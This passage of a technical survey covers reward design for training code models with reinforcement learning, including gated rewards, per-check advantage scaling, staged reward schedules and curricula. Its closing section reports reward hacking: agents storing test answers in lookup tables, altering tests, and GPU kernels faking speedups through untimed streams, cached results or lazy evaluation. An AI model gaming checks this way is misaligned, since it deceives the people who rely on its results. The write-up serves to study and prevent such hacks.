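- Soft gate: $R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + p\,R_{\text{reason}}$
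- Hard gate: $R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + R_{\text{tests}}\,R_{\text{reason}}$

With direct addition, a correct program never ranks below a wrong one in the same format, because the reasoning score can add at most 1. Yet direct addition did worst of the three methods over 500 updates on LiveCodeBench, and the hard gate did best. Under direct addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while the programs stopped improving.

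GRPO's scaling may explain this. When every program in a group is wrong, the reasoning score is often the only thing that varies, so it determines the whole update. The policy can then learn to raise that score without ever writing a correct program. A hard gate gives no reasoning reward in those groups. The soft gate gives some whenever a program passes a few tests, which is consistent with its middle ranking.

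The hard gate also lets the model learn from groups in which every program is correct, since the binary reward alone gives them no signal. But GRPO enlarges small differences in these groups, as it does with timing noise, and a scorer that is wrong on more than a third of pairs could easily misrank programs with similar reasoning.

Even so, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct did better when trained with the gated score, averaging 58.5% over several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained with only the format and test rewards. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 46 of 166 problems instead of 39.

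In a shorter experiment of 400 updates, Fan and colleagues combined the gated score with CodeRL's ladder. The model solved 40 problems with the ladder, 42 with the gated score and 45 with both. They take this as evidence that the two rewards complement each other. However, the totals differ by only a few problems, and the combination solved fewer hard problems (5) than the gated score alone (7).

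### Scaling each check separately

A different remedy is to keep the sum but change when the scaling happens. At Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute a separate advantage for each reward term and then add them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of program $i$ on check $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that check. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more checks does not make the updates larger.

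Suppose a group has two programs, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one program fails both. GRPO gives the programs advantages of -1 and +1 whether the other program passes one check or both. GDPO, before its final step, gives -1 and +1 if the other program passes one check, and -2 and +2 if it passes both.

In a plain sum, a check whose scores vary widely can dominate the others even when they have substantial weights. Scaling each check separately also prevents this, which is the reason *Decomposer* (2026) gives for using GDPO to train a model that turns symbolic music into programs.

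For code, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 problems. They rewarded it for the fraction of tests passed and for staying within a length limit, but the length reward counted only if every test passed. Some runs added a third reward for code that executed without errors. The table averages their results over four sets of problems.

| Rewards | Algorithm | Tests passed | Programs with errors | Answers over the length limit |
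|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and length | GRPO | 60.9% | 21.0% | 12.3% |
| Tests and length | GDPO | 63.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| Tests, length and no errors | GRPO | 61.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| Tests, length and no errors | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.8% | 12.1% |

With two rewards, the share of tests passed was 2.5 points higher under GDPO than under GRPO. With three, GDPO matched GRPO on tests and did better on errors and length. Adding the reward for running without errors cut errors sharply, but under GDPO the share of tests passed fell by 1.4 points. Earlier work on compile rewards also found that getting more programs to run did not increase the number that were correct.

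GDPO does not solve the problem of tiny ladder values, and it can extend that problem to groups that contain a correct program. This happens in the earlier table's group with one correct program if correctness and the ladder are separate terms and the correct program shares the top rung with the one that prints wrong output. The wrong-output program then gets -0.58 for correctness and +0.90 for the ladder. With equal weights, its total is +0.33 (summed before rounding), so the update makes it more likely, whereas GRPO's -0.45 made it less likely. Preventing this requires a ladder weight below about 0.64 times the correctness weight. The weights do have an effect here, because GDPO applies them after the scaling.

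Removing the division altogether also gave poor results in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from -3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the right format under GRPO, 81% under GDPO, and none without the division. The format reward's smaller range may have been the cause, because without scaling, a reward's range acts as part of its weight.

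### When changing the weights has little effect

Liu and colleagues tested reward weights most directly on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit is much easier to learn than answering correctly. The policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 updates, and its accuracy dropped during that time.

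They then kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems changed by no more than 1.3 points. It rose clearly only at 0.25. When a reward is easy to earn, a policy will learn to earn it at almost any weight.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a much larger effect. On AIME, GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and GDPO's from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% for GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% for GDPO, so part of the gain came from longer reasoning. With this gate in place, lowering the length weight relaxed the limit steadily, as expected. Weights seem to work better for fine adjustment after a gate sets the priorities.

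Simply adding the rewards can also fail, even when each is useful by itself. Ouyang and colleagues found that doing so often made diffusion models collapse, and that introducing the rewards gradually largely prevented this.

### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based reward, the kind Zhang proposed for code-editing agents, never changes which policies are best. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function that scores a state $s$, called a *potential*. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

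$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies the same, even if $\Phi$ is a poor guide to progress. The theorem also has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates: without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus on steps is safe, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant.

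When a policy writes a program, the state is the task plus the tokens so far, and each step adds a token. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over a program of $T$ tokens add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. The starting state $s_0$ is the task itself, which is the same for every program. The final state $s_T$ is the finished program. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes the condition this creates for tasks that end: the potential of every final state must be zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every program, and, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves, every policy's average reward shifts by the same amount.

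A ladder breaks this condition because it rewards a finished program for how far it got, which amounts to giving final states different potentials. A bonus that keeps the guarantee could add 0.1 while a half-written program still parses, but it would have to subtract the 0.1 at the end.

The potential-based shaping theorem is of little use for GRPO with one reward per program. A shaping term that satisfies the theorem's condition adds the same constant to the reward of every program in a group, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. The term therefore provides no signal when every program in the group fails, and any whole-program bonus that does provide one falls outside the theorem's guarantee. Potential-based shaping can help only when the algorithm assigns credit within a program, as PPO does with its critic.

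A ladder can still leave the best policy unchanged if every correct program earns the same reward and every wrong one earns less, as in CodeRL. If the policy is able to solve the problem every time, its average reward is highest when it always does so. When a gate adds a speed term, the best policy writes the fastest correct programs, as the designer intended.

That result does not cover policies that are still learning. Suppose a program earns 0 if it does not compile, 0.10 if it prints wrong output and 1 if it is correct. A policy that always prints wrong output averages 0.10, while one that is right 5% of the time and otherwise fails to compile averages 0.05. The ladder therefore ranks a policy that never solves the problem above one that sometimes does, and a binary reward would reverse that order. Training has to pass through imperfect policies like these, and it can get stuck among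 them even when an always-correct policy would earn the highest reward.

### Assigning the checks to tokens

Some checks can identify which part of a program they concern, so their sum can give different tokens different rewards. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes such a system, trained with PPO. As the policy writes code, a grammar checker flags tokens that break Python's syntax. Ruff, a static analysis tool, looks for errors, poor style and possible security flaws, and the system traces each problem to the tokens responsible. Test results do not point to any particular line, so the system spreads their reward evenly over the code.

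For ordinary Python, the weights were 0.7 for unit tests and 0.1 each for syntax, Ruff's findings and the match with a reference program's data flow. If the test reward is all or nothing, as the paper's description suggests, these weights rank every correct program above every incorrect one, since the other three terms add at most 0.3. With partial credit, an incorrect program could rank higher. A correct program could score only 0.7 if the other three checks added nothing, while a program that passed three of four tests and got full marks on the other three checks would score 0.825.

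After training on 5,000 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version with more tests.

The team also trained the model to write programs for a service robot. The reward gave a weight of 0.8 to whether the robot could carry out the program in a simulator, and 0.1 each to the syntax and Ruff checks. The table shows the results on 80 test tasks.

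| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Impossible action in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Ran, but did not complete the task | 0 | 27 |
| Completed the task | 0 | 14 |

Most programs moved past the Python errors, but of the 69 that reached the simulator, only 14 did what the instruction asked.

Neither experiment compared the full reward with tests or the simulator alone, or token-level rewards with a single reward at the end, so the results don't show whether the sum, the weights or the assignment to tokens produced the gains. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say that such ablations are still needed. They also list length bias as a problem to fix. If every token of a correct program receives the same positive reward, a 200-token program receives twice the total reward of a 100-token program, so the policy can increase its reward by writing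 longer code.

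## Introducing rewards in sequence during training

A policy trained on a sum of rewards has to respond to all of them at once. A reward schedule introduces them in turn, usually from the easiest check to the hardest. The case for this is that later skills depend on earlier ones. A program must parse before it can run, and run before it can give right answers, so the chance of a correct program is a product:

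$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{parses}) \times P(\text{runs} \mid \text{parses}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{runs})$$

Suppose half of a policy's programs parse, half of those run, and 4% of the ones that run are correct. Then 1% of all programs are correct, and 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one correct program. If training first raises the parsing and running rates to 95% each, and the 4% stays the same, 3.6% of all programs are correct and 44% of groups contain at least one. The test reward can then reinforce a correct program in about three times as many groups.

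This calculation assumes that the last factor stays at 4%. It could fall, for example if the policy learned to avoid crashes by writing programs that do less.

GRPO limits the effect of a schedule, because any reward that is the same for a whole group already cancels out. The schedule therefore matters mainly in groups where several rewards vary at once and may favour different programs. It can also save time, because a parser runs much faster than a test suite.

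### Deciding when to move on

The simplest rule is to change the reward after a fixed number of updates. Li and colleagues switched from pass rate to binary reward this way, and Nanbeige4.1-3B's developers added their reward for time complexity in a separate second phase. A fixed switch is easy to reproduce, but the designer has to guess how long each stage will take.

Another rule starts the next stage when the policy's recent average score passes a threshold, such as 0.8. This adapts to the policy, but a stage can end too early or never end. A policy whose code already parses 90% of the time leaves a syntax stage almost immediately, while one that levels off at 75% never leaves it.

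A third rule waits for progress to stall. Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, measure the current stage's score on held-out problems every two updates. Once a stage has at least 12 measurements, they fit a straight line to the latest eight,

$$m_t = a + b\,t + \epsilon_t$$

and test whether the slope $b$ is above zero, at a one-sided 5% level. If the test finds no upward trend twice in a row, the system restores the stage's best checkpoint and starts the next stage.

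The test doesn't require a target score, but slow progress can look like a stall. With eight measurements, the test detects a trend only if the correlation between score and time is above about 0.62. If the true score rises by 0.2 points per measurement and random variation is about 1 point, the test misses the improvement about 70% of the time.

### Five rewards alone, summed and in sequence

Ouyang and colleagues compared single rewards, sums and schedules in the same study. They used two models that write from left to right, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B, and two 7-billion-parameter diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Each run used GRPO for up to 719 updates on 1,438 hard problems from AceCoder's dataset, with a single random seed. The five rewards all range from 0 to 1:

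- **Format:** 1 if a fixed rule can extract code from the answer.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses.
- **Static checking:** the score out of ten from Pylint, a tool that looks for faults and poor style in Python, divided by ten. It counts only if the code parses.
- **Similarity:** closeness to a reference program, with a weight of 0.3 on the text and 0.7 on the syntax tree.
- **Execution:** the fraction of tests passed.

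The first experiment used one reward at a time. The table averages pass@1 over HumanEval, MBPP, the extended version of each, and LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 70.7% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Format | 70.4% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| Syntax | 71.4% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 58.6% |
| Similarity | 69.9% | 71.1% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
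| Static checking | 70.0% | 71.2% | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| Execution | 72.6% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract says that static checking improved three of the four models, and the average scores support this. Qwen2.5-Coder is the exception, with lower scores on three of the five benchmarks. For the other three models, static checking scored higher than execution in ten of 15 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in four, so the paper overstates the results when it calls static checking consistently superior to the other rewards for these models. For Seed-Coder, the averages for static checking and execution differ by only 0.1 points.

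The next two experiments covered only Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder. One added the rewards together. The other introduced them in a fixed order (format, syntax, static checking, execution), moving on when the policy's recent score on the current reward reached a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. Some runs left out static checking.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder, average | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, average |
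|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 71.1% | 65.2% | 53.9% |
| Execution alone | 91.5% | 72.6% | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Three rewards, summed | 88.4% | 72.2% | 48.8% | 46.5% |
| Three in sequence, threshold 0.5 | 89.6% | 71.9% | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| Three in sequence, threshold 0.8 | 90.2% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 52.9% |
| Four rewards, summed | 87.2% | 71.1% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| Four in sequence, threshold 0.5 | 88.4% | 71.9% | 63.4% | 53.3% |
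| Four in sequence, threshold 0.8 | 90.2% | 72.6% | 64.6% | 54.0% |

For DiffuCoder, introducing four rewards in sequence mostly prevented the damage done by summing them. Its HumanEval score started at 65.2% and fell to 57.3% after training on the sum, but only to 64.6% after the better sequence. That sequence left its average over the five benchmarks within 0.1 points of its starting value. Training with static checking alone did better.

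Ouyang and colleagues think the sequence helped because the rewards interfere with each other when summed. But training on execution alone also lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score, so the sequence may have helped by leaving less time for the execution reward. They do not report when each run changed stage, so a run with the 0.8 threshold could have spent much of its training on static checking, the best single reward for this model.

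For Qwen2.5-Coder, the best sequence of rewards scored 90.2% on HumanEval, compared with 91.5% for the execution reward alone. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that gap is about two problems, and the three-point gain from execution training is about five problems. The paper says that introducing rewards in sequence improved most of this model's scores compared with summing them, but with three rewards, sequencing lowered three of the five scores.

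A further experiment suggests that such gains may have little to do with learning to solve problems. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easy problems instead of hard ones, the format reward alone raised its HumanEval score to 91.5%, and so did the syntax reward, although neither measures whether a program is correct.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are more sensitive to rewards because their output length is nearly fixed, whereas other models can respond partly by changing the length of their answers. They did not test this idea, and the training settings also differed. The diffusion models could generate at most 256 tokens instead of 2,048, and their rewards were not divided by the standard deviation. The experiments with several rewards included only one model of each kind.

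In the last experiment, which compared running times, execution rewards took 2.06 times as long as format and syntax rewards for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.93 times as long for Seed-Coder, while static checking and similarity added little time. For the diffusion models, all the rewards took roughly the same time because generating the programs was already slow. The rewards that need no execution also levelled off sooner, so they are a quick way to start training, provided that the policy does not learn undesirable behaviour from them.

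### DHRCL: changing the emphasis in stages

DHRCL uses four rewards: the fraction of tests passed, whether the program runs without error, a syntax score, and similarity to the syntax tree of a reference program. For the syntax score, a parser that tolerates errors splits the code into units such as loops and assignments. The score is the share of valid units, weighted by length, so partly valid code gets partial credit.

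In every stage, the reward has the form

$$R = r_{\text{pass}} + r_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the reward that the stage emphasises, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the other two. The weight $\alpha$ is an average over the current batch.

| Stage | Emphasised reward | Rewards with weight $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ is the average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Syntax | Running, tree similarity | Syntax score |
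| Execution | Running | Syntax, tree similarity | Running without error |
| Final | Tree similarity | Syntax, running | Tests passed |

The weight $\alpha$ reduces the later rewards while the policy's average syntax score is low. If that average is 0.3, the reward for running counts for less than a third of its full value. But Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3-8B, whose code already parsed in 88% of benchmark samples. If the programs it wrote during training parsed about as often, $\alpha$ started near 0.9 and the first stage was almost the same as adding all four rewards.

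DHRCL also changes how strongly each token affects the update. In the syntax stage, a token's weight is proportional to the probability $p$ that the policy gave it, so the update mainly strengthens or weakens choices that were already likely. In the execution stage, all tokens count equally. In the final stage, the weight is proportional to $1-p$, so the update concentrates on tokens to which the policy gave low probability. The weights always average 1 over a program. For example, in a two-token program with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 in the first stage, and 0.25 and 1.75 in the last.

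Wang and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds on KodCode and averaged pass@1 over six benchmarks. The last column shows the number of updates each version took to match the binary reward's final validation score, divided by the number the binary reward took.

| Reward | Average pass@1 | Relative number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 44.8% | |
| Binary | 47.9% ± 0.2 | 1.00 |
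| Pass rate | 48.4% ± 0.2 | 0.79 |
| All four, fixed sum | 49.1% ± 0.3 | 0.70 |
| All four, fixed stages | 49.6% ± 0.3 | 0.58 |
| All four, adaptive stages | 50.3% ± 0.2 | 0.49 |

Adaptive stages beat the fixed sum by 1.2 points, which is large compared with the variation between seeds. The half-point gap between the fixed sum and fixed stages is only about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. The difference in speed is larger than the difference in final scores.

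It is less clear that the timing of the stages produced the gain. The fixed version changed stage after 160 and 300 updates, and the adaptive version after a median of 140 and 280. A shift of 20 updates seems too small to explain a gain of 0.7 points. The adaptive rule also restores the best checkpoint at the end of each stage, which could explain some of the difference.

The token weights matter too. Without them, adaptive stages reached 49.4%, only 0.3 points above the fixed sum. It is unclear which weights the fixed-sum run used, because the weights depend on the stage and a fixed sum has no stages. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order of the weights, the score fell to 49.2%.

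Tree similarity requires a reference program for every training problem. Without it, DHRCL's score fell from 50.3% to 49.7%. This was still higher than the 49.2% scored by VeRPO, the strongest competing method, which weights tests by difficulty. DHRCL's lead over VeRPO shrank as model size increased, from 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 1.1 at 8 billion and 0.7 at 14 billion. Larger models make fewer of the basic errors that the early stages address.

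The most informative result is which kinds of errors remained. In the next table, the first column combines syntax errors, crashes and timeouts, and the last column gives the share of correct programs among those that finished running.

| Training | Did not finish | Wrong answer | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 57.8% |
| Binary | 20.1% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 59.9% |
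| Pass rate | 18.7% | 32.9% | 48.4% | 59.5% |
| VeRPO | 17.1% | 33.7% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| DHRCL | 13.6% | 36.1% | 50.3% | 58.2% |

With DHRCL, the share of programs that failed to finish was 6.5 percentage points lower than with the binary reward. The share of correct programs rose by 2.4 points and the share of wrong answers by 4.1. Programs that ran were slightly less likely to be correct than with the binary reward, so DHRCL's whole advantage came from getting more programs to run. The additional programs that ran may have been for harder problems, so the policy did not necessarily become worse at finding algorithms. The paper's separate figures for execution success differ somewhat from these but show the same pattern.

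### Solving problems that the policy had never solved

A schedule can help most when the binary reward gives no signal. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming tasks created partly to study this case. The main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. A program reads and removes colours from the front of the tape, can add colours to the end, and accepts or rejects each robot. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these programs, so no model could have seen it during pretraining.

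One family of puzzles, called HAS, asks for a factory that accepts a tape if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved none of them, even with 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then tried three rewards:

- With the binary reward alone, the policy learned nothing, since every group was degenerate.
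- With the pass rate alone, it passed more tests for about 100 updates and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- With the pass rate first and then the binary reward, it stayed below 1% for about 450 updates after the switch, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If 0.01% of programs were correct at the switch, a correct one would appear about once every 13 updates. Under the pass-rate reward, the many groups without a correct program would dominate the update and keep pushing the policy towards partial solutions. Those groups contribute nothing under the binary reward, so a single correct program determines the whole update. This may be why the pass rate helped at first and later hindered training.

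The similarity of the tasks also helps explain the sudden rise. One failed program rejected a tape as soon as a colour broke the sequence, so it could find the sequence only at the start of the tape. After training, the policy's program instead returned to an earlier state and kept looking. Every puzzle in the family needs this idea, so a success on one helps with the others.

Ordinary benchmarks differ in both respects. Contest problems call for many different algorithms, and a policy can usually solve some of them from the start. When Li and colleagues made the same switch on contest problems, their policy could already solve a large share of them, and the binary reward worked just as well by itself. The two results are compatible because the pass rate can help a policy reach its first correct programs but helps little when the policy already writes some.

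Sun and colleagues report that a short period of pass-rate training also makes learning faster and smoother when the policy occasionally succeeds. But it failed on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles in which the program has to put a sequence at the front of the tape but can only add colours at the end. The pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the policy never produced a complete solution.

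A sudden rise can also occur without a schedule. On another set of DELTA tasks, which require programs that simulate bouncing objects, the policy could solve a few problems at the start. Sun and colleagues trained it with the binary reward throughout, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near update 200.

The long flat period is a problem for rules based on stalled progress. DHRCL also applies its trend test to the final stage and stops training when the test fails twice. On the HAS puzzles, that rule would probably have ended training hundreds of updates before the rise. A threshold on complete solutions would also have failed, because the policy would never have reached it during the pass-rate stage.

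Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the wait before the policy began to improve. One saved correct answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The policy began to improve sooner but then took longer to reach its final level. The other also showed the policy its failed tests and let it continue writing. Improvement began earlier still, but training was less stable.

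### Does the easier reward have to come first?

Sijwali and Saha (2026) challenge the usual order in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the binary reward first and partial credit for parsing, running and printing output afterwards. On 100 test problems, 63% of the model's programs parsed and 9% passed at least one test. With partial credit from the start, only 27% parsed. Training with the binary reward alone made the model worse than the supervised model it started from.

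This is weak evidence that the binary reward should come first. In Sijwali and Saha's earlier pilot with 20 problems, the best run continued from the checkpoint of another PPO run, so it had more training than the run that started fresh. That checkpoint produced far fewer programs that parsed than the supervised model did, so the starting point is unlikely to explain the better result. More training or chance is a likelier explanation, and the larger study may have the same weakness. Passing one test is also far from solving a problem, and the larger study reports no run in the opposite order.

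Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAROT*, changed the order of the tests instead. They had strong language models write four sets of tests for each of about 15,000 problems: basic, intermediate, complex and edge cases. A reference program had to pass them all. The reward is a weighted sum of the pass rates on the sets in use:

$$R = \sum_l \alpha_l\,w_l\,r_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the pass rate on set $l$, $w_l$ is its weight, and $\alpha_l$ is the share of training devoted to it. One schedule starts with basic tests and adds the other sets after 20%, 40% and 60% of training. Another starts with complex tests and adds the basic ones last.

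The best order depended on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did best when training emphasised basic tests, while the 7-billion-parameter version did best with complex tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which specialises in code, behaved more like the larger general model. If a policy already passes the basic tests, its programs all score the same on them, so a stage devoted to those tests wastes training.

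Park and colleagues compared seven strategies for each model, and some of them would come out ahead by chance. The strategies also differ in both weights and order. The weights have no effect in the first stage of a schedule, though, because that stage uses only one set of tests and GRPO cancels any constant factor.

### Staging the task instead of the reward

A designer can also keep the reward fixed and make the tasks harder over time. Sun and colleagues tried this as another way to train a policy to solve the HAS puzzles. They first trained the policy on basic puzzles, then on one of two families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. Training on a pattern-matching family led to near-complete success on HAS, but training on a family about comparing binary numbers did not. The intermediate tasks had to teach a related skill, and a designer may not know in advance which tasks do.

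Tasks for learning an unfamiliar programming library can be ordered by how much of the library they require. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks that needed one library function, then on tasks that combined two to four, and finally on complete programs. The model trained with this curriculum solved 55.4% of test tasks, compared with 52.7% for ordinary GRPO. The curriculum run also had extra rewards for code quality and for agreement between samples, so the order of the tasks may not have caused the whole gain.

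StepCoder builds the easier tasks from known solutions. Dou and colleagues first give the policy the task description and most of a reference program, and train it to write the rest. As the policy succeeds more often, they give it less of the program, until it has only the description. For the second-largest task, the first exercise might supply a correct program up to its last `if` statement. The training uses CodeRL's four reward levels throughout.

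The reasoning is that each conditional statement is another place to go wrong. Suppose a solution has three, and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time. It writes the whole program correctly only 2.7% of the time, but if it is given everything before the last conditional, it finishes correctly 30% of the time. Once practice raises that to 90%, it can complete the last two conditionals correctly 27% of the time. The policy therefore produces enough correct endings to learn from at every stage.

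If a reference program has $E$ conditional statements, StepCoder uses $\lceil\sqrt{E}\rceil$ stages and moves the starting point back by $\lceil E/\lceil\sqrt{E}\rceil\rceil$ conditionals each time. For a program with nine conditionals, it uses three stages and moves back three conditionals at a time. It moves the starting point back when the policy's success rate on that problem passes a threshold. StepCoder leaves the reference code out of the loss, so the policy never trains on it.

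StepCoder also ignores code that did not run during the tests, because it could not have affected the reward. Dou and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using PPO on a DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters. The table shows pass@1 on about 1,840 problems from APPS+.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.4% | 18.7% | 3.6% | 29.2% |
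| Ordinary PPO | 53.7% | 20.1% | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| Ignoring code that did not run | 58.7% | 21.7% | 7.1% | 34.6% |
| Completing longer parts | 58.4% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| Both | 59.7% | 23.5% | 8.6% | 36.1% |

The curriculum alone added 3.8 points to ordinary PPO. With the other change already in place, it added 1.5 points, or about 28 problems. Competition problems should benefit most from shorter steps. The share solved rose from 5.0% to 8.6%, but that is only about five more of the 140 problems.

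The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On HumanEval, StepCoder scored 78.7% and ordinary PPO scored 78.0%, a difference of one problem. On MBPP, they scored 67.0% and 65.0%.

StepCoder needs a reference program for every training problem, so it loses one advantage of learning from execution. But it uses those programs very differently from how supervised training does. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to copy the APPS+ solutions, its APPS+ score rose by only 0.6 points and its HumanEval score fell from 78.0% to 55.5%.

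## Programs that earn the reward without doing the task

A computer cannot directly measure whether a program does what somebody wanted, so every execution-based reward measures something related, such as tests passed or time taken. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the designer meant to reward. It can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because if a sampled program gets the reward through a shortcut, the update makes that program more likely, just as it would a real solution.

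GRPO reinforces shortcuts most strongly on problems that the policy cannot solve. A program that passes the tests through a shortcut gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one in a group of 16 to pass, but only +0.88 if eight correct programs also pass.

### Honest mistakes and programs aimed at the check

A wrong program can pass weak tests without being a hack. In the task of returning the second-largest value, a program that returns the smallest value passes three of the four tests. It reflects a misreading of the task, and it passes because the tests are too easy. A program that stores the four test inputs with their answers passes all four tests without solving the task. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the policy would have written a different program if the tests had been different. With other tests, it would still have written the smallest-value program, but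 it would have stored different answers.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found both kinds when they gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways the task description required. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each part of a query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts could not share information.

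On a C compiler task, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up when tested. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the system chose the table because its visible score was higher. No training was involved, but selecting programs by their test score creates much the same pressure as training on that score. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, and most of the gap between visible and hidden scores came from features that did not work together.

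Better tests can expose an honest mistake, but they do not help much if the program can alter the tests. The main kinds of hack differ in which part of the reward they exploit:

| Reward | What the program does instead of the task | Why the check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Running without error | Something trivial, such as printing a constant | The check does not look at the answer |
| Passing tests | Returns stored answers to known inputs | The tests contain no new inputs |
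| Passing tests | Changes the tests or the way they compare outputs | The program can reach the checker |
| Fixing a known bug | Copies the published fix | The fix is somewhere the agent can read |
| Speed | Moves work outside the timed period, reuses old results or shrinks the task | The timer does not cover all the work |

### False speedups in GPU kernels

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels, with reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company confirmed that the flaw had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases. It also reported other exploits,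 apologised, and promised to revise its results. Sakana's system used evolutionary search with existing language models, so an optimiser can find such flaws without training a policy.

In *CUDA-L1*, reinforcement learning produced programs that exploited a flaw in the benchmark's timing. The benchmark timed only the main queue of work on the GPU, so some programs appeared faster by moving their work to other queues. Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of 250 programs. It produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times, compared with the average of 3.12 times they reported after fixing the timing code and completing their method.

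They also found programs that reduced the size of the task, and programs that returned a stored result for a new input. The stored results should have failed the correctness check, but it tolerated small numerical differences, and a few were close enough to pass. GitHub users found another trick, in which a program returned an object that did the calculation only when the checker compared its value, after the timer had stopped. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents using delayed calculation and stored results on a newer set of kernel tasks.

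Some hacks fake the kernel itself rather than its speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds that appeared in training, including programs that defined a kernel but never called it and programs that ran the kernel but ignored its result. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) notes that copying the PyTorch reference passes the correctness check at about the original speed. Such a copy earns any reward for correctness, even when the speed term adds nothing.

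### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

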